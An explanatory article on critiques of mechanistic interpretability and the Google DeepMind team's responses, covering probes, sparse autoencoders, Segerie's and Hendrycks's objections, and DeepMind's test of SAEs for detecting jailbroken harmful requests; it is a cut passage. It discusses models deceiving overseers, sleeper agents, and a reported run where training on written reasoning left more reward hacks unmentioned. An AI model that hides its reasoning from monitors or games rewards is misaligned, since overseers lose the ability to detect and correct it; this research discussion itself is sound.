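# Critiques of mechanistic interpretability and the Google DeepMind team's responses

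## What mechanistic interpretability is and why it was expected to help

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by identifying the components and computations inside it that cause its behaviour. Many people took up the work for safety reasons, hoping that if they could read what goes on inside an AI system, they could catch one that deceives its users or pursues goals its developers never intended. Critics outside the AI companies argued in 2023, and again in 2025, that the research does little to achieve this. The leader of Google DeepMind's interpretability team had compiled the list of reasons for doing the research that the first critic set out to rebut, and during 2025 the team gave up part of its own earlier position.

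### Why a trained network is opaque

A language model is a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations. It first turns text into lists of numbers. Each layer then multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as setting negative results to zero. The last layer predicts the next piece of text. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them.

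A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets a model's weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction improves the predictions. Anyone who has the model can print out every weight and record every activation, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they are for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because developers set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

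Researchers describe that structure in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the activations seem to represent. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation. In early image models, researchers found that a feature for cars drew on features for wheels lower in the picture. In Amodei's example from a language model, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

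Some neurons in a language model represent a single feature, but in 2021 Anthropic's researchers found that most responded to several unrelated words and concepts, which makes them harder to interpret. They explained this as superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features by giving each its own direction in the plane, such as (0.6, 0.8) for hostility in a message, (−1, 0) for French text and (0.6, −0.8) for computer code. This works well enough as long as the three seldom occur together. But a unit of hostility and a unit of code each raise the first neuron's activation by 0.6, so somebody who watches only that neuron cannot tell which of the two is present.

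*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, challenges this account. Its working hypothesis is that the classic tangled neurons in the image model InceptionV1 came mostly from architectural flaws and weak tools. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model size or training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If the same holds for language models, researchers spent a good deal of effort trying to separate concepts that were never tangled together. However, the research at issue between 2022 and 2025 mostly started from the assumption of superposition.

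### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Suppose the two neurons above have activations x = (1, 1.5) on some message. Three tools recur throughout the dispute, and each does something different with this vector.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one chosen property. Its output is

p = σ(w·x + b)

where w holds one weight per neuron, b is an offset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers collect activations from messages that people have labelled as hostile or not, and fit w and b so that p matches the labels. With w = (1, 2) and b = −2, the sum is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, and p is about 0.88: probably hostile. A piece of code might produce the activations (1.08, −1.44). The first neuron looks almost the same as before, but p falls to about 0.02, because the probe reads the direction and ignores the question of what any single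 neuron means. The price is that someone must already know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, which leaves open whether the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each item is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

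f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training commonly minimises a sum of two terms,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many items or large strengths. Suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions for hostility, French and code, the encoder uses the same directions, and the offsets are zero. The encoder's sums for x = (1, 1.5) are then 1.8, −1 and −0.6, so f = (1.8, 0, 0), which means hostility at strength 1.8 and nothing else. The decoder returns (1.08, 1.44), a squared error of 0.01.

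An exact reconstruction is also possible, with 1.875 of hostility and 0.125 of French. Which answer is better depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the one-item answer has a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 and the exact one has a loss of 0.20, so training favours the one-item answer. At λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.028 and 0.020, so training favours the exact answer, which includes French. Every SAE has to trade accuracy against sparsity, and the formula doesn't reward dictionary items for matching human concepts. People, or another AI model, name the items afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is active. Using SAEs, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

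The last tool changes activations instead of reading them. A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, with a strength α:

x + αv

Researchers can obtain v by recording activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = −1.8, the example becomes (−0.08, 0.06), and the probe's output drops from 0.88 to about 0.12. The later layers compute from the altered numbers, so the model's reply may change too. If it does, that is some evidence that the direction plays a causal role. In its best-known demonstration of this kind of intervention, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

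SAEs and probes also represent two approaches to interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, in which researchers start with the network's parts and try to work out what each one does, from concept-based work, in which they start with a concept and look for where the network represents it. At its most ambitious, reverse engineering aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review). A probe that detects hostile messages does little to advance that aim, but it may still be useful.

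### Nanda's list of reasons

The fullest early account of how interpretability might make AI safer was *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (Nanda, 2022), published on 11 March 2022. Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, collected the arguments he had heard for how the research would reduce existential risk from AI. A theory of impact here means an explanation of how a line of research would lower risk. Nanda announced 19 theories but listed 20. He called them scattered and early-stage, and stressed that they were his own opinion and not Anthropic's. They fall into about five groups.

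Several of the expected benefits concern auditing. Developers could inspect a finished model for misalignment, meaning goals other than the intended ones, and release it only if confident that it was safe. Checking only for deception would be much easier, and Nanda thought it plausible even if researchers could only look at random parts of the model and identify the features and circuits there. He saw this as the approach to take if interpretability turned out to be harder than he hoped. Inspection could also begin during training, before a model was capable enough to hide anything, so that developers could stop a bad run before spending large sums on it and try again.

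Other items are about prediction. If researchers understood how networks work and how that changes with size, they might be able to extrapolate to future systems, as they could with a scientific law. Nanda's example is the induction head, a component that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the induction head raises the probability of "B". Induction heads form abruptly during training, which suggests that capabilities can arrive in jumps. Researchers might also look inside current models for failures that theorists have predicted, which would provide evidence for or against those predictions.

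In a third set, interpretability helps other alignment work. Researchers could see why a model gave a bad answer, and so learn more from each experiment. Human feedback could reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons. Where AI systems help train their successors, each step could include a check that the system is still aligned. Trustworthy AIs near human level could use interpretability tools on more powerful ones. Nanda also lists building an interpretability tool into the training objective, which is riskier because the model might learn to pass the tool's checks without becoming safer.

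Interpretability could also improve norms and regulation. Companies that can inspect each other's systems have more reason to trust each other. Regulators could write better rules if audits were possible, and interpreting a model before release could become part of normal due diligence. Nanda borrows an analogy from Chris Olah, who led the interpretability work at Anthropic. People who have only seen bridges made from piled-up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge. Once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when it is missing.

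The remaining theories concern what models know. Under "microscope AI", people would train a system on a hard task, study how it does the task, and then do the task themselves without deploying the system as an agent. A related proposal would favour models whose behaviour has a short internal explanation, in the hope that such models report what they know rather than what a human would expect to hear. One item that fits no group is the question of whether the field needs a theory of impact, given that understanding black-box systems could hardly fail to help.

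The twenty routes make a weaker case than their number suggests, because they are not independent and most of them assume that the tools will work on powerful models. A small discussion group scored the first nineteen, in what Nanda described as very off-the-cuff takes. Help for other alignment research ranked first, followed by auditing for deception and auditing in general. Microscope AI, regulation and cooperation between developers ranked last. Segerie later answered the list almost item by item.

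### Why looking inside might beat watching behaviour

The strongest case for auditing is that a deceptive model can give the answers its testers want, so good answers on a behavioural test do not distinguish it from a safe model. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but is not reliable.

Faking internal processing seems harder than faking outputs. Nanda reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented internally, so even a sophisticated deceiver whose outputs gave nothing away might be easy to detect from its activations. He wrote that if aliens were reading his mind, he would have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts in a way that evaded their tools.

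Others in the discussion group were less sure. They suggested that a person who knows about the mind-reader might prepare habits in advance and act on them, so that no deceptive thought occurs during the scan. They were also keener than Nanda to use the tools in training, which might steer it away from deceptive models while those were still too crude to fool anything. Nanda expected training to break the tools. This is the central disagreement, because his argument assumes that the internals are under no pressure to look innocent.

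Amodei's essay is the most prominent later statement of the same position, and it keeps that condition. He wants developers to treat interpretability as a test set for alignment, training a model with other methods and then using interpretability as an independent check. He says they should be very hesitant to train on the results and should not run the check too often in one production run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training. His long-run goal is an "MRI for AI" that would detect many flaws, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that the field would get there within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that reliably detects most model problems by 2027.

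The evidence Amodei could offer in 2025 was more limited. In one exercise at Anthropic, a red team planted a flaw in a model and several blue teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can contribute to an investigation, but not that looking inside the model was necessary, and Amodei conceded a gap between the theory and its practical value.

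*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from the long-term pursuit of full understanding towards research likely to affect safety work within 18 months. The old argument for interpretability has become stronger in one respect, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so tests based only on outputs and written reasoning may detect less. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda gave up the hope that interpretability would reliably find deception.

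### The DeepMind team and its critics

Nanda was working independently when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023), and he later led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In an April 2024 update, the team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) listed interpretability as one of the three big bets of the company's AGI safety group. The team designed two new kinds of SAE that improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and found in blinded studies that their features were no harder to interpret. It also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for every layer of two small open models. These results concerned the quality of the SAEs themselves, and the team later tested whether SAEs beat simpler methods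 at a safety task.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, now executive director of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, set out to criticise Nanda's list but ended up writing a much broader attack, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, works on representation engineering, a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons at once. He and Laura Hiscott wrote *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), partly in reply to Amodei's essay, published a few weeks earlier.

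## Segerie's 2023 critique and the replies to it

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* appeared in August 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many AI safety researchers post. Segerie limited the critique to large GPT-style models and warned readers that he had chosen to make claims that were too strong rather than spell out every exception. He called the research commendable and wanted some people to do it, but he objected that too many were doing it and neglecting other work as a result.

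### Whether another method would do better

Segerie's most general claim is that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Going through Nanda's list, he repeatedly wrote "not the most direct way" beside the items. He argued that people audit a model by talking to it and looking at its answers, and that those who want AI developers to cooperate can work on governance. He also pointed to a survey of experts in which none of the 50 statements about what AI labs should do mentions interpretability.

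On prediction, Segerie discussed Nanda's example of the induction head. Researchers could detect the jump in ability without looking inside the model, by measuring its errors throughout training and testing when it became able to copy a random series of tokens (pieces of text). Looking inside showed that induction heads had formed at the same time, but Segerie did not see how this would help anyone forecast the next jump. Nanda had also asked in what world understanding black-box systems would not be helpful, and Segerie answered that it was one with limited money and researchers.

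This is an argument about opportunity cost, so it needs a reason to expect the alternatives to stay ahead, as well as evidence that interpretability had achieved little by 2023.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, in a comment on the post, called this the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo would look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and quick feedback from reality, and thought interpretability had both. Segerie replied that this argument proves too much, since it could excuse a researcher from ever examining whether a direction is promising. Ngo's test does rule out some research, because it demands quick feedback, but it doesn't show that interpretability will provide the kind of understanding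 safety requires, or provide it in time. Another commenter compared the problem to superconductors, saying that a theory of how they work would not by itself produce one that is cheap to manufacture.

Segerie had asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected their interpretability work to achieve. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied in a personal capacity. He saw the work mainly as a bet on new "affordances", things researchers could learn to do with a model and then use to build safety techniques. One example concerned debate, a proposed method in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments. If a tool could check what topics a model was "thinking about", debaters could also criticise each other's internal reasoning, though Shah was unsure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. Another tool might identify the considerations that determine a model's decision,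 which would help testers construct difficult cases. He didn't try to work backwards from such uses to current projects because he thought it very hard to predict which affordances years of further work would bring.

Shah also wanted to apply interpretability to practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, though he did not necessarily expect it to beat other methods yet. He said a task "keeps you honest", because researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at it. Some colleagues disagreed because they thought work aimed at a task may avoid fundamental problems such as superposition. In his defence of interpretability, Shah left Segerie's claim about the methods of 2023 largely unchallenged but disputed what follows from it. The DeepMind team made a version of Shah's test its official strategy in December 2025.

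Segerie had objected that interpretability work could also advance capabilities, and that training a model against an interpretability tool partly trains it to fool the tool. Shah then asked why he had singled out interpretability, since both objections seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models. Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance, and had chosen interpretability as a narrow target to practise his writing on. He argued that humanity survives above a certain level of coordination, but that there is no such threshold for interpretability. He wanted DeepMind to use its prestige for papers that help governance and to leave interpretability to people outside the big labs, since it needs little computing power.

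Ngo objected that most research on coordination is shallow, and that Segerie had asserted the value of his alternatives without arguing for it. Segerie conceded that he had not yet made the case for them. His first argument is therefore incomplete, because it shows that interpretability had a poor record without examining the record of the alternatives.

### Auditing for deception

Nanda had suggested that examining random parts of a model might be enough to detect deception. Segerie couldn't see how. He gave the example of a circuit that researchers had reverse-engineered in GPT-2, a small language model. The circuit helps GPT-2 choose "Mary" over "John" at the end of a sentence, but understanding it doesn't show whether a model deceives anyone. He also cited a scale by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that divides interpretability into eight levels, of which only the top two offer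 some means of dealing with deception. He judged that the field had reached level two and had already run into negative results at level four.

His more fundamental premise, also from Hubinger, is that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but may still seize it when the chance comes. It could behave well simply because it has concluded that obedience is a good strategy whenever an overseer is present.

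This is a good argument against searching for an active plot, but it also applies to behavioural tests, which will miss the same model unless they present a convincing opportunity. It leaves open whether a tool could detect the disposition before the model acts on it. Segerie later found some evidence that one could. He was very surprised by how well simple linear probes detected "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. He still wanted to know whether this would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful, and he expected that an SAE trained only on text without the trigger would find no deception feature at all.

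Nanda's random sampling has a better defence than Segerie allowed. Roger Dearnaley offered it in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues. Suppose that scheming alters a fraction q of a model's circuits, and that researchers can recognise an altered circuit when they see one. The chance that n randomly chosen circuits include none of the altered ones is

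(1 − q)^n

If 1% of a network's circuits are suspicious, a sample of 300 circuits will miss all of them about 5% of the time, but if only 0.01% are, it will miss them all 97% of the time. Sampling could therefore work if scheming is widespread in the network, but it also requires recognising a suspicious circuit, which Segerie said nobody could do.

Segerie also repeated an older argument by Shah that even a successful audit may not help. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been safe without it. If it finds a danger, the developer holds the model back and somebody less careful releases a similar one. An audit changes the outcome only if the developer can fix the problem or the finding persuades others to stop, and Segerie thought there were more direct ways to persuade them.

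### Listing a model's features

Enumerative safety is the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Segerie considered it doomed, mainly because no feature is dangerous in itself. If researchers visualise a channel in an image model and it looks like a gun, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise guns, as a luggage scanner should. He later made the same point about lying. A feature for lies could mean that a model knows about lies, is able to lie or is actually lying.

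The properties that worry safety researchers are also combinations of ordinary abilities. A model's awareness of its own situation probably draws on features for the date, its location and what its user needs, and removing those would make it less useful. Some of the relevant computation may happen outside the network, as when a model looks up a recipe and follows it. Finally, because of superposition, checking neurons one at a time is not enough. Researchers would have to check sets of neurons, or every direction in the activations, which Segerie considered computationally hopeless.

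SAEs weakened the last of these objections within months, because they extract a finite list of directions. They don't resolve the gun example. To tell whether a gun feature belongs to a scanner or a weapon, researchers would have to establish when the feature is active and how the rest of the network uses it, which is much harder than naming it.

The researcher Abram Demski agreed that enumerative safety fails, at least in this version. He thought much of the rest of Segerie's case was that existing interpretability work is unimpressive, which he considered an important point but a weak argument against the theories of impact themselves. "We can just do better work," he wrote. His own plans were closest to "retargeting the search", in which researchers would find the part of a model that represents its goal and replace the goal, without needing a full list of features. Segerie had called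 the idea promising but doubted that it could be used reliably against deception.

Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research defended interpretability against Segerie in a public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. In the comments on the December dialogue, he raised a different problem with SAEs. He imagined a model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An SAE trained on the later layers might produce features for "giraffe" and "elephant", although nothing in those layers uses the concept of a giraffe. Someone who set the fifty numbers by hand could get a unicorn, for which the SAE had no feature. A complete list of SAE features could therefore describe the data without explaining how the model works.

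A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that language models are less vulnerable to this, because they perform a huge number of unrelated tasks but only about one at a time. Sam Marks reported a partial test in which he and his collaborators trained SAEs on a small language model, then on the same model with random weights. With random weights, most features followed no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones just responded to a particular token. The features from the trained model looked much better, which is evidence that SAEs pick up something the model has learned. Marks still agreed that the criticism was valid.

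### Reading a model's written reasoning

Segerie's main alternative was to make it unnecessary to look inside models. He didn't think a network could plan a takeover in a single pass through its layers. Under a hypothesis proposed by Fabien Roger, the first human-level systems would have to write out much of their reasoning in English, and Segerie thought monitoring that text would be far easier than probing activations. He put the chance that models would reason this way at about 60%, while Roger put it at 20%. Segerie also wanted regulation and training methods that would make this kind of reasoning more likely.

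Hubinger disagreed in a comment on the post. He thought deception was even harder to detect and discourage by other methods than by interpretability. A model does not have to write down its deception in a legible form, he argued. Even if it did, developers would still have to get rid of the deception, and training the model not to write it down might just teach the model to hide it better.

Google has since observed something similar. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training pressure on the written reasoning cut hacking-related wording by 61%, while the share of reward hacks (ways of cheating the scoring) that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage, including a comparison with a similar run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions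 of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

The result concerns cheating on tasks, not a long-term plan to deceive, but it supports the mechanism Hubinger described. It is a reason not to train on a model's written reasoning, which developers can still read without training on it. Hubinger hoped interpretability would work better by letting developers select directly for the thought processes they want, but this approach faces the same difficulty. Segerie had already quoted the warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and Nanda also expected that training against interpretability tools would break them.

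Monitoring written reasoning also requires models to keep reasoning in writing. Segerie later warned against designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Wider adoption of such designs would make Segerie's alternative less able to replace examining models' internals.

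### False confidence, capabilities and junior researchers

Segerie thought interpretability might do harm overall, partly by creating a false sense of understanding. He recalled spending five hours on the mechanism of induction heads and coming away convinced that he understood much more than he did. Researchers had already found that many popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image a model relies on were misleading. He also suspected that some safety research served mainly to make the big labs' other work look legitimate.

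The other danger Segerie saw was that understanding how models work would help people build stronger ones. He said that the discovery of induction heads had already led to better architectures, and that a method very similar to an interpretability technique was speeding up models' output. He concluded that once interpretability became useful, it would be too dangerous to publish. He also complained that the field reinforced the idea that people must build dangerous AIs and then align them. Ngo strongly rejected that kind of argument. He wrote that refusing to do useful work because it may encourage others to do bad work is seldom right in practice, and that the way to make a system safe by design is to understand what goes on inside it. Segerie replied that someone still has to weigh the good against the bad.

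His last major complaint was about how many people entering AI safety chose interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons.

The person who had run that round of ARENA replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and did not even have to concern safety. By the organiser's account, participants' views of interpretability had moved in both directions during the course, while their views of technical safety research in general had improved more uniformly. The organiser also said they had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety work. The reply shows that 14 out of 16 is a poor measure of how many researchers interpretability diverts. But the organiser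 granted that the programme may have focused too much on interpretability, and Ngo agreed that people were probably overweighting it.

### Segerie's review of his own post

Segerie later reviewed the post for LessWrong's annual retrospective and graded his claims by how likely he now thought they were to be right. His main grades were as follows.

| Claim in 2023 | Later estimate that it was right | Segerie's comment |
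|---|---|---|
| Another method probably does better | 30–70% | Basically right so far, but perhaps not in future |
| Interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems | Over 90% | It had still not predicted them reliably |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | A little too strong; auditing without interpretability is much simpler |
| Listing all features is not feasible | 30–70% | SAEs worked surprisingly well, with many problems left |
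| A list of features would not make a model safe | 70–90% | Dangerous and harmless uses share the same features |
| The work gives a false sense of control | 70–90% | People had already claimed that interpretability was solved |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Useful SAEs would probably not boost capabilities much |
| Junior researchers should spread out more | Over 90% | Training programmes had since broadened |

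He softened his view mainly because of two developments. SAEs had made more progress than he thought possible, although he noted that a model performs very poorly when only 65% of the variance in its activations is reconstructed. Because of representation engineering, he also came to think that steering might be more than a new form of prompting.

Segerie wrote that he could not name one mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a goal outside interpretability on a realistic task. Elsewhere in the same review, he discussed a possible example from the company Sieve, which reported that SAEs steered a model better than rival techniques in a case where prompts exceeded 10,000 tokens and models ignored the instructions in them. He found this interesting but thought it might still be a toy problem.

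Segerie also moved closer to Ngo's view, writing that he should have been more charitable to the indirect benefits of understanding models. His priorities did not change, however. The first major demonstrations of deception had come from prompting and other behavioural work, and he thought the labs' safety policies and evaluations had reduced risk much more than their interpretability research.

### What Nanda replied

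Segerie thanked Nanda, among others, for feedback and discussions. Nanda responded most fully to the issues in the December 2023 dialogue, though it did not answer the post point by point. Greenblatt brought up the post there and said it had dissuaded him from writing something similar. He thought Segerie had generalised too far, from doubts about mechanistic interpretability to doubts about more modest uses of a model's internals. He also thought Segerie had not made clear that some speculative bets are worth funding without a theory of impact.

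Nanda basically agreed that the work was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability, though he hesitated to call it "very far from being useful" because the future of a young field is so uncertain. He was "fairly pessimistic" about enumerative safety, and thought that ruling out a deceptive feature would require explaining something like 99.9% of a model.

Nanda did not accept that every use of interpretability needs such a high standard. He thought it might be enough to explain an important part of how a model does something, or the gist of it. When Greenblatt argued that explanations must recover about 99% of a large model's performance, Nanda called part of the reasoning compelling, but replied that what matters for safety may lie in a few crucial places where a stronger model succeeds and a weaker one fails. He admitted that he would be notably less optimistic if he came to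 believe the 99% figure. His best example of a component explained across all kinds of text was a part of GPT-2 that suppresses copying. The explanation reached 77%, or 30–40% in a stricter version.

Nanda also doubted that research needs a carefully worked-out route to impact. He thought it might be enough for a direction to seem promising and get some feedback from reality. Buck Shlegeris, another participant, accepted that researchers can do without such a route if they can show improving results on some task, but he worried about work that had neither. He urged Nanda to steer his students towards immediately useful projects, including ones outside mechanistic interpretability. Nanda was already planning some in which students would try to find out why models refuse requests or invent facts, then use what they learned to change that behaviour.

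## Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 essay and the record it cites

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that mechanistic interpretability was probably attempting something impossible, whereas Segerie had mostly asked whether interpretability was the best way to make AI safer. They describe mechanistic interpretability as an effort to reverse-engineer AI systems by finding the specific neurons and circuits responsible for given tasks. They argue that models are too complex to explain this way, and that more than a decade of trying has produced almost nothing. They would let some of the research continue with fewer resources, but would plan on it failing.

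### Complexity and compression

To Hendrycks and Hiscott, a complex system has a huge number of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections, and it shows patterns that a few components alone would not. Scientists usually study such systems through these patterns. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of single neurons. People can't fully explain their own choices either. For example, a driver often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott think modern AI models are similarly complex, and that researchers merely assume the models reason in steps a human could follow.

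They also argue that an explanation a person can keep in mind would have to be about a billion times smaller than an advanced model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If so short a description captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

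Ryan Greenblatt had set out a less extreme target in 2023, in comments under Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He wrote that for mechanistic interpretability to succeed fully, researchers would have to divide a model into parts and understand almost any randomly chosen part well enough to account for 90% of the optimisation that went into it. This means roughly that a model rebuilt from such explanations would work as well as the original did after 90% of its training. The explanations would probably have to account for well above 99% of the loss, and so recover nearly all of the model's predictive performance.

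Greenblatt thought that human concepts might make the explanation a thousand times smaller than the model, but not much smaller than that. For a model with a trillion parameters, counting one bit per parameter and ten bits per word, its length would be

10¹² / (1,000 × 10) = 10⁸ words

or 200,000 pages of 500 words. He called this a minimum. Developers often store parameters at 16 bits each, which would bring the total to 3.2 million pages.

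Greenblatt's figures support the essay on this point, because nobody could hold 200,000 pages in mind. But people could use an explanation that long without holding it all in mind, just as programmers work on software that no single person has read in full by looking up the parts they need. Greenblatt's version of success includes being able to query the explanation. The compression argument therefore rules out explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but not in a very long reference work. The accuracy requirement looks like the bigger obstacle. Greenblatt noted that research on curve-detecting neurons in an image model had explained about 50% of the loss, which he thought was probably well under 10% of the optimisation.

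The complexity and compression arguments don't rule out a partial explanation that answers one question. For example, whether a model represents that a user wants help with a crime is a yes-or-no question, however large the model is. The point about edge cases still limits what a partial explanation can show. Finding a hidden goal would tell researchers something important even if most of the model remained unexplained, but if they found nothing, the goal could still be in the unexplained part. Greenblatt doubted the value of modest successes for a different reason. He thought simpler, higher-level methods would answer the narrow questions first, so bottom-up work would be useful only if it achieved very ambitious success.

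Potts (2025) answers the complexity objection in general terms in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argues that biologists have not given up on understanding organisms, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is only partly convincing, because people designed the training process but not the structure it produced. Researchers do, however, have much better access to a network than to a brain. As Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2025 podcast interview, they can see every activation, change one thing and run the model again under otherwise identical conditions.

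Neither Nanda nor his team appears to have published a direct reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott. The interview, recorded after the essay came out, never mentions it, but the host did raise the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's similar objection that particle physics is the wrong level for explaining the Second World War. Nanda answered that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet cell biology underlies many cancer treatments. He also said that no atom corresponds to the economic forces in wartime Britain, whereas models sometimes do have directions for quite abstract things. He accepted that the field had fixated on one level of analysis and wanted it to try several. But he did not want people to "massively scale down" investment in mechanistic interpretability, which conflicts with the essay's main recommendation.

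### The record before sparse autoencoders

For their second argument, Hendrycks and Hiscott list five techniques or studies that caused excitement and then disappointed. Two concern single neurons. Feature visualisation (2015) shows what activates a chosen neuron in an image model. Some neurons seemed to respond to specific things such as whiskers, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Images that aren't hand-picked also tend to be too strange to interpret. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern. On another dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences.

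DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, is a clearer case of reverse engineering. It took the researchers months to find a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Saliency maps don't fit the essay's own definition of mechanistic interpretability, because they highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision and identify no neurons or circuits. Researchers who set layers of a model to random values found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could hardly have shown what the model had learned. This was a serious failure, but of a different kind of interpretability. SAEs do belong on the list because, although they look for directions instead of neurons, much of the hope for them was that they would supply the parts for reverse engineering.

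That leaves four relevant examples, all chosen because they disappointed. They don't establish the essay's claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent", because that would also require looking for successes. For example, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues found chess concepts inside DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Potts lists several cases where interpretability helped people improve models, including new architectures that followed from the discovery of induction heads.

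On safety, however, Potts largely agrees with the critics. He says he still cannot point to a success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits, weights or activations gave a warning or helped to fix it.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The last of the five examples is the most informative because it directly compares SAEs with a simpler method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team, published it in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against. The team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already help with some task that people outside interpretability care about.

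The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. It took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, then added jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contained.

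There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 "out of distribution" examples, which came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were absent from the training data. For example, the training set included a "cocky genius" role-play, while the "evil confidant" jailbreak appeared only in the out-of-distribution set. This set mattered most because a monitor that recognises only familiar jailbreaks would be of little use.

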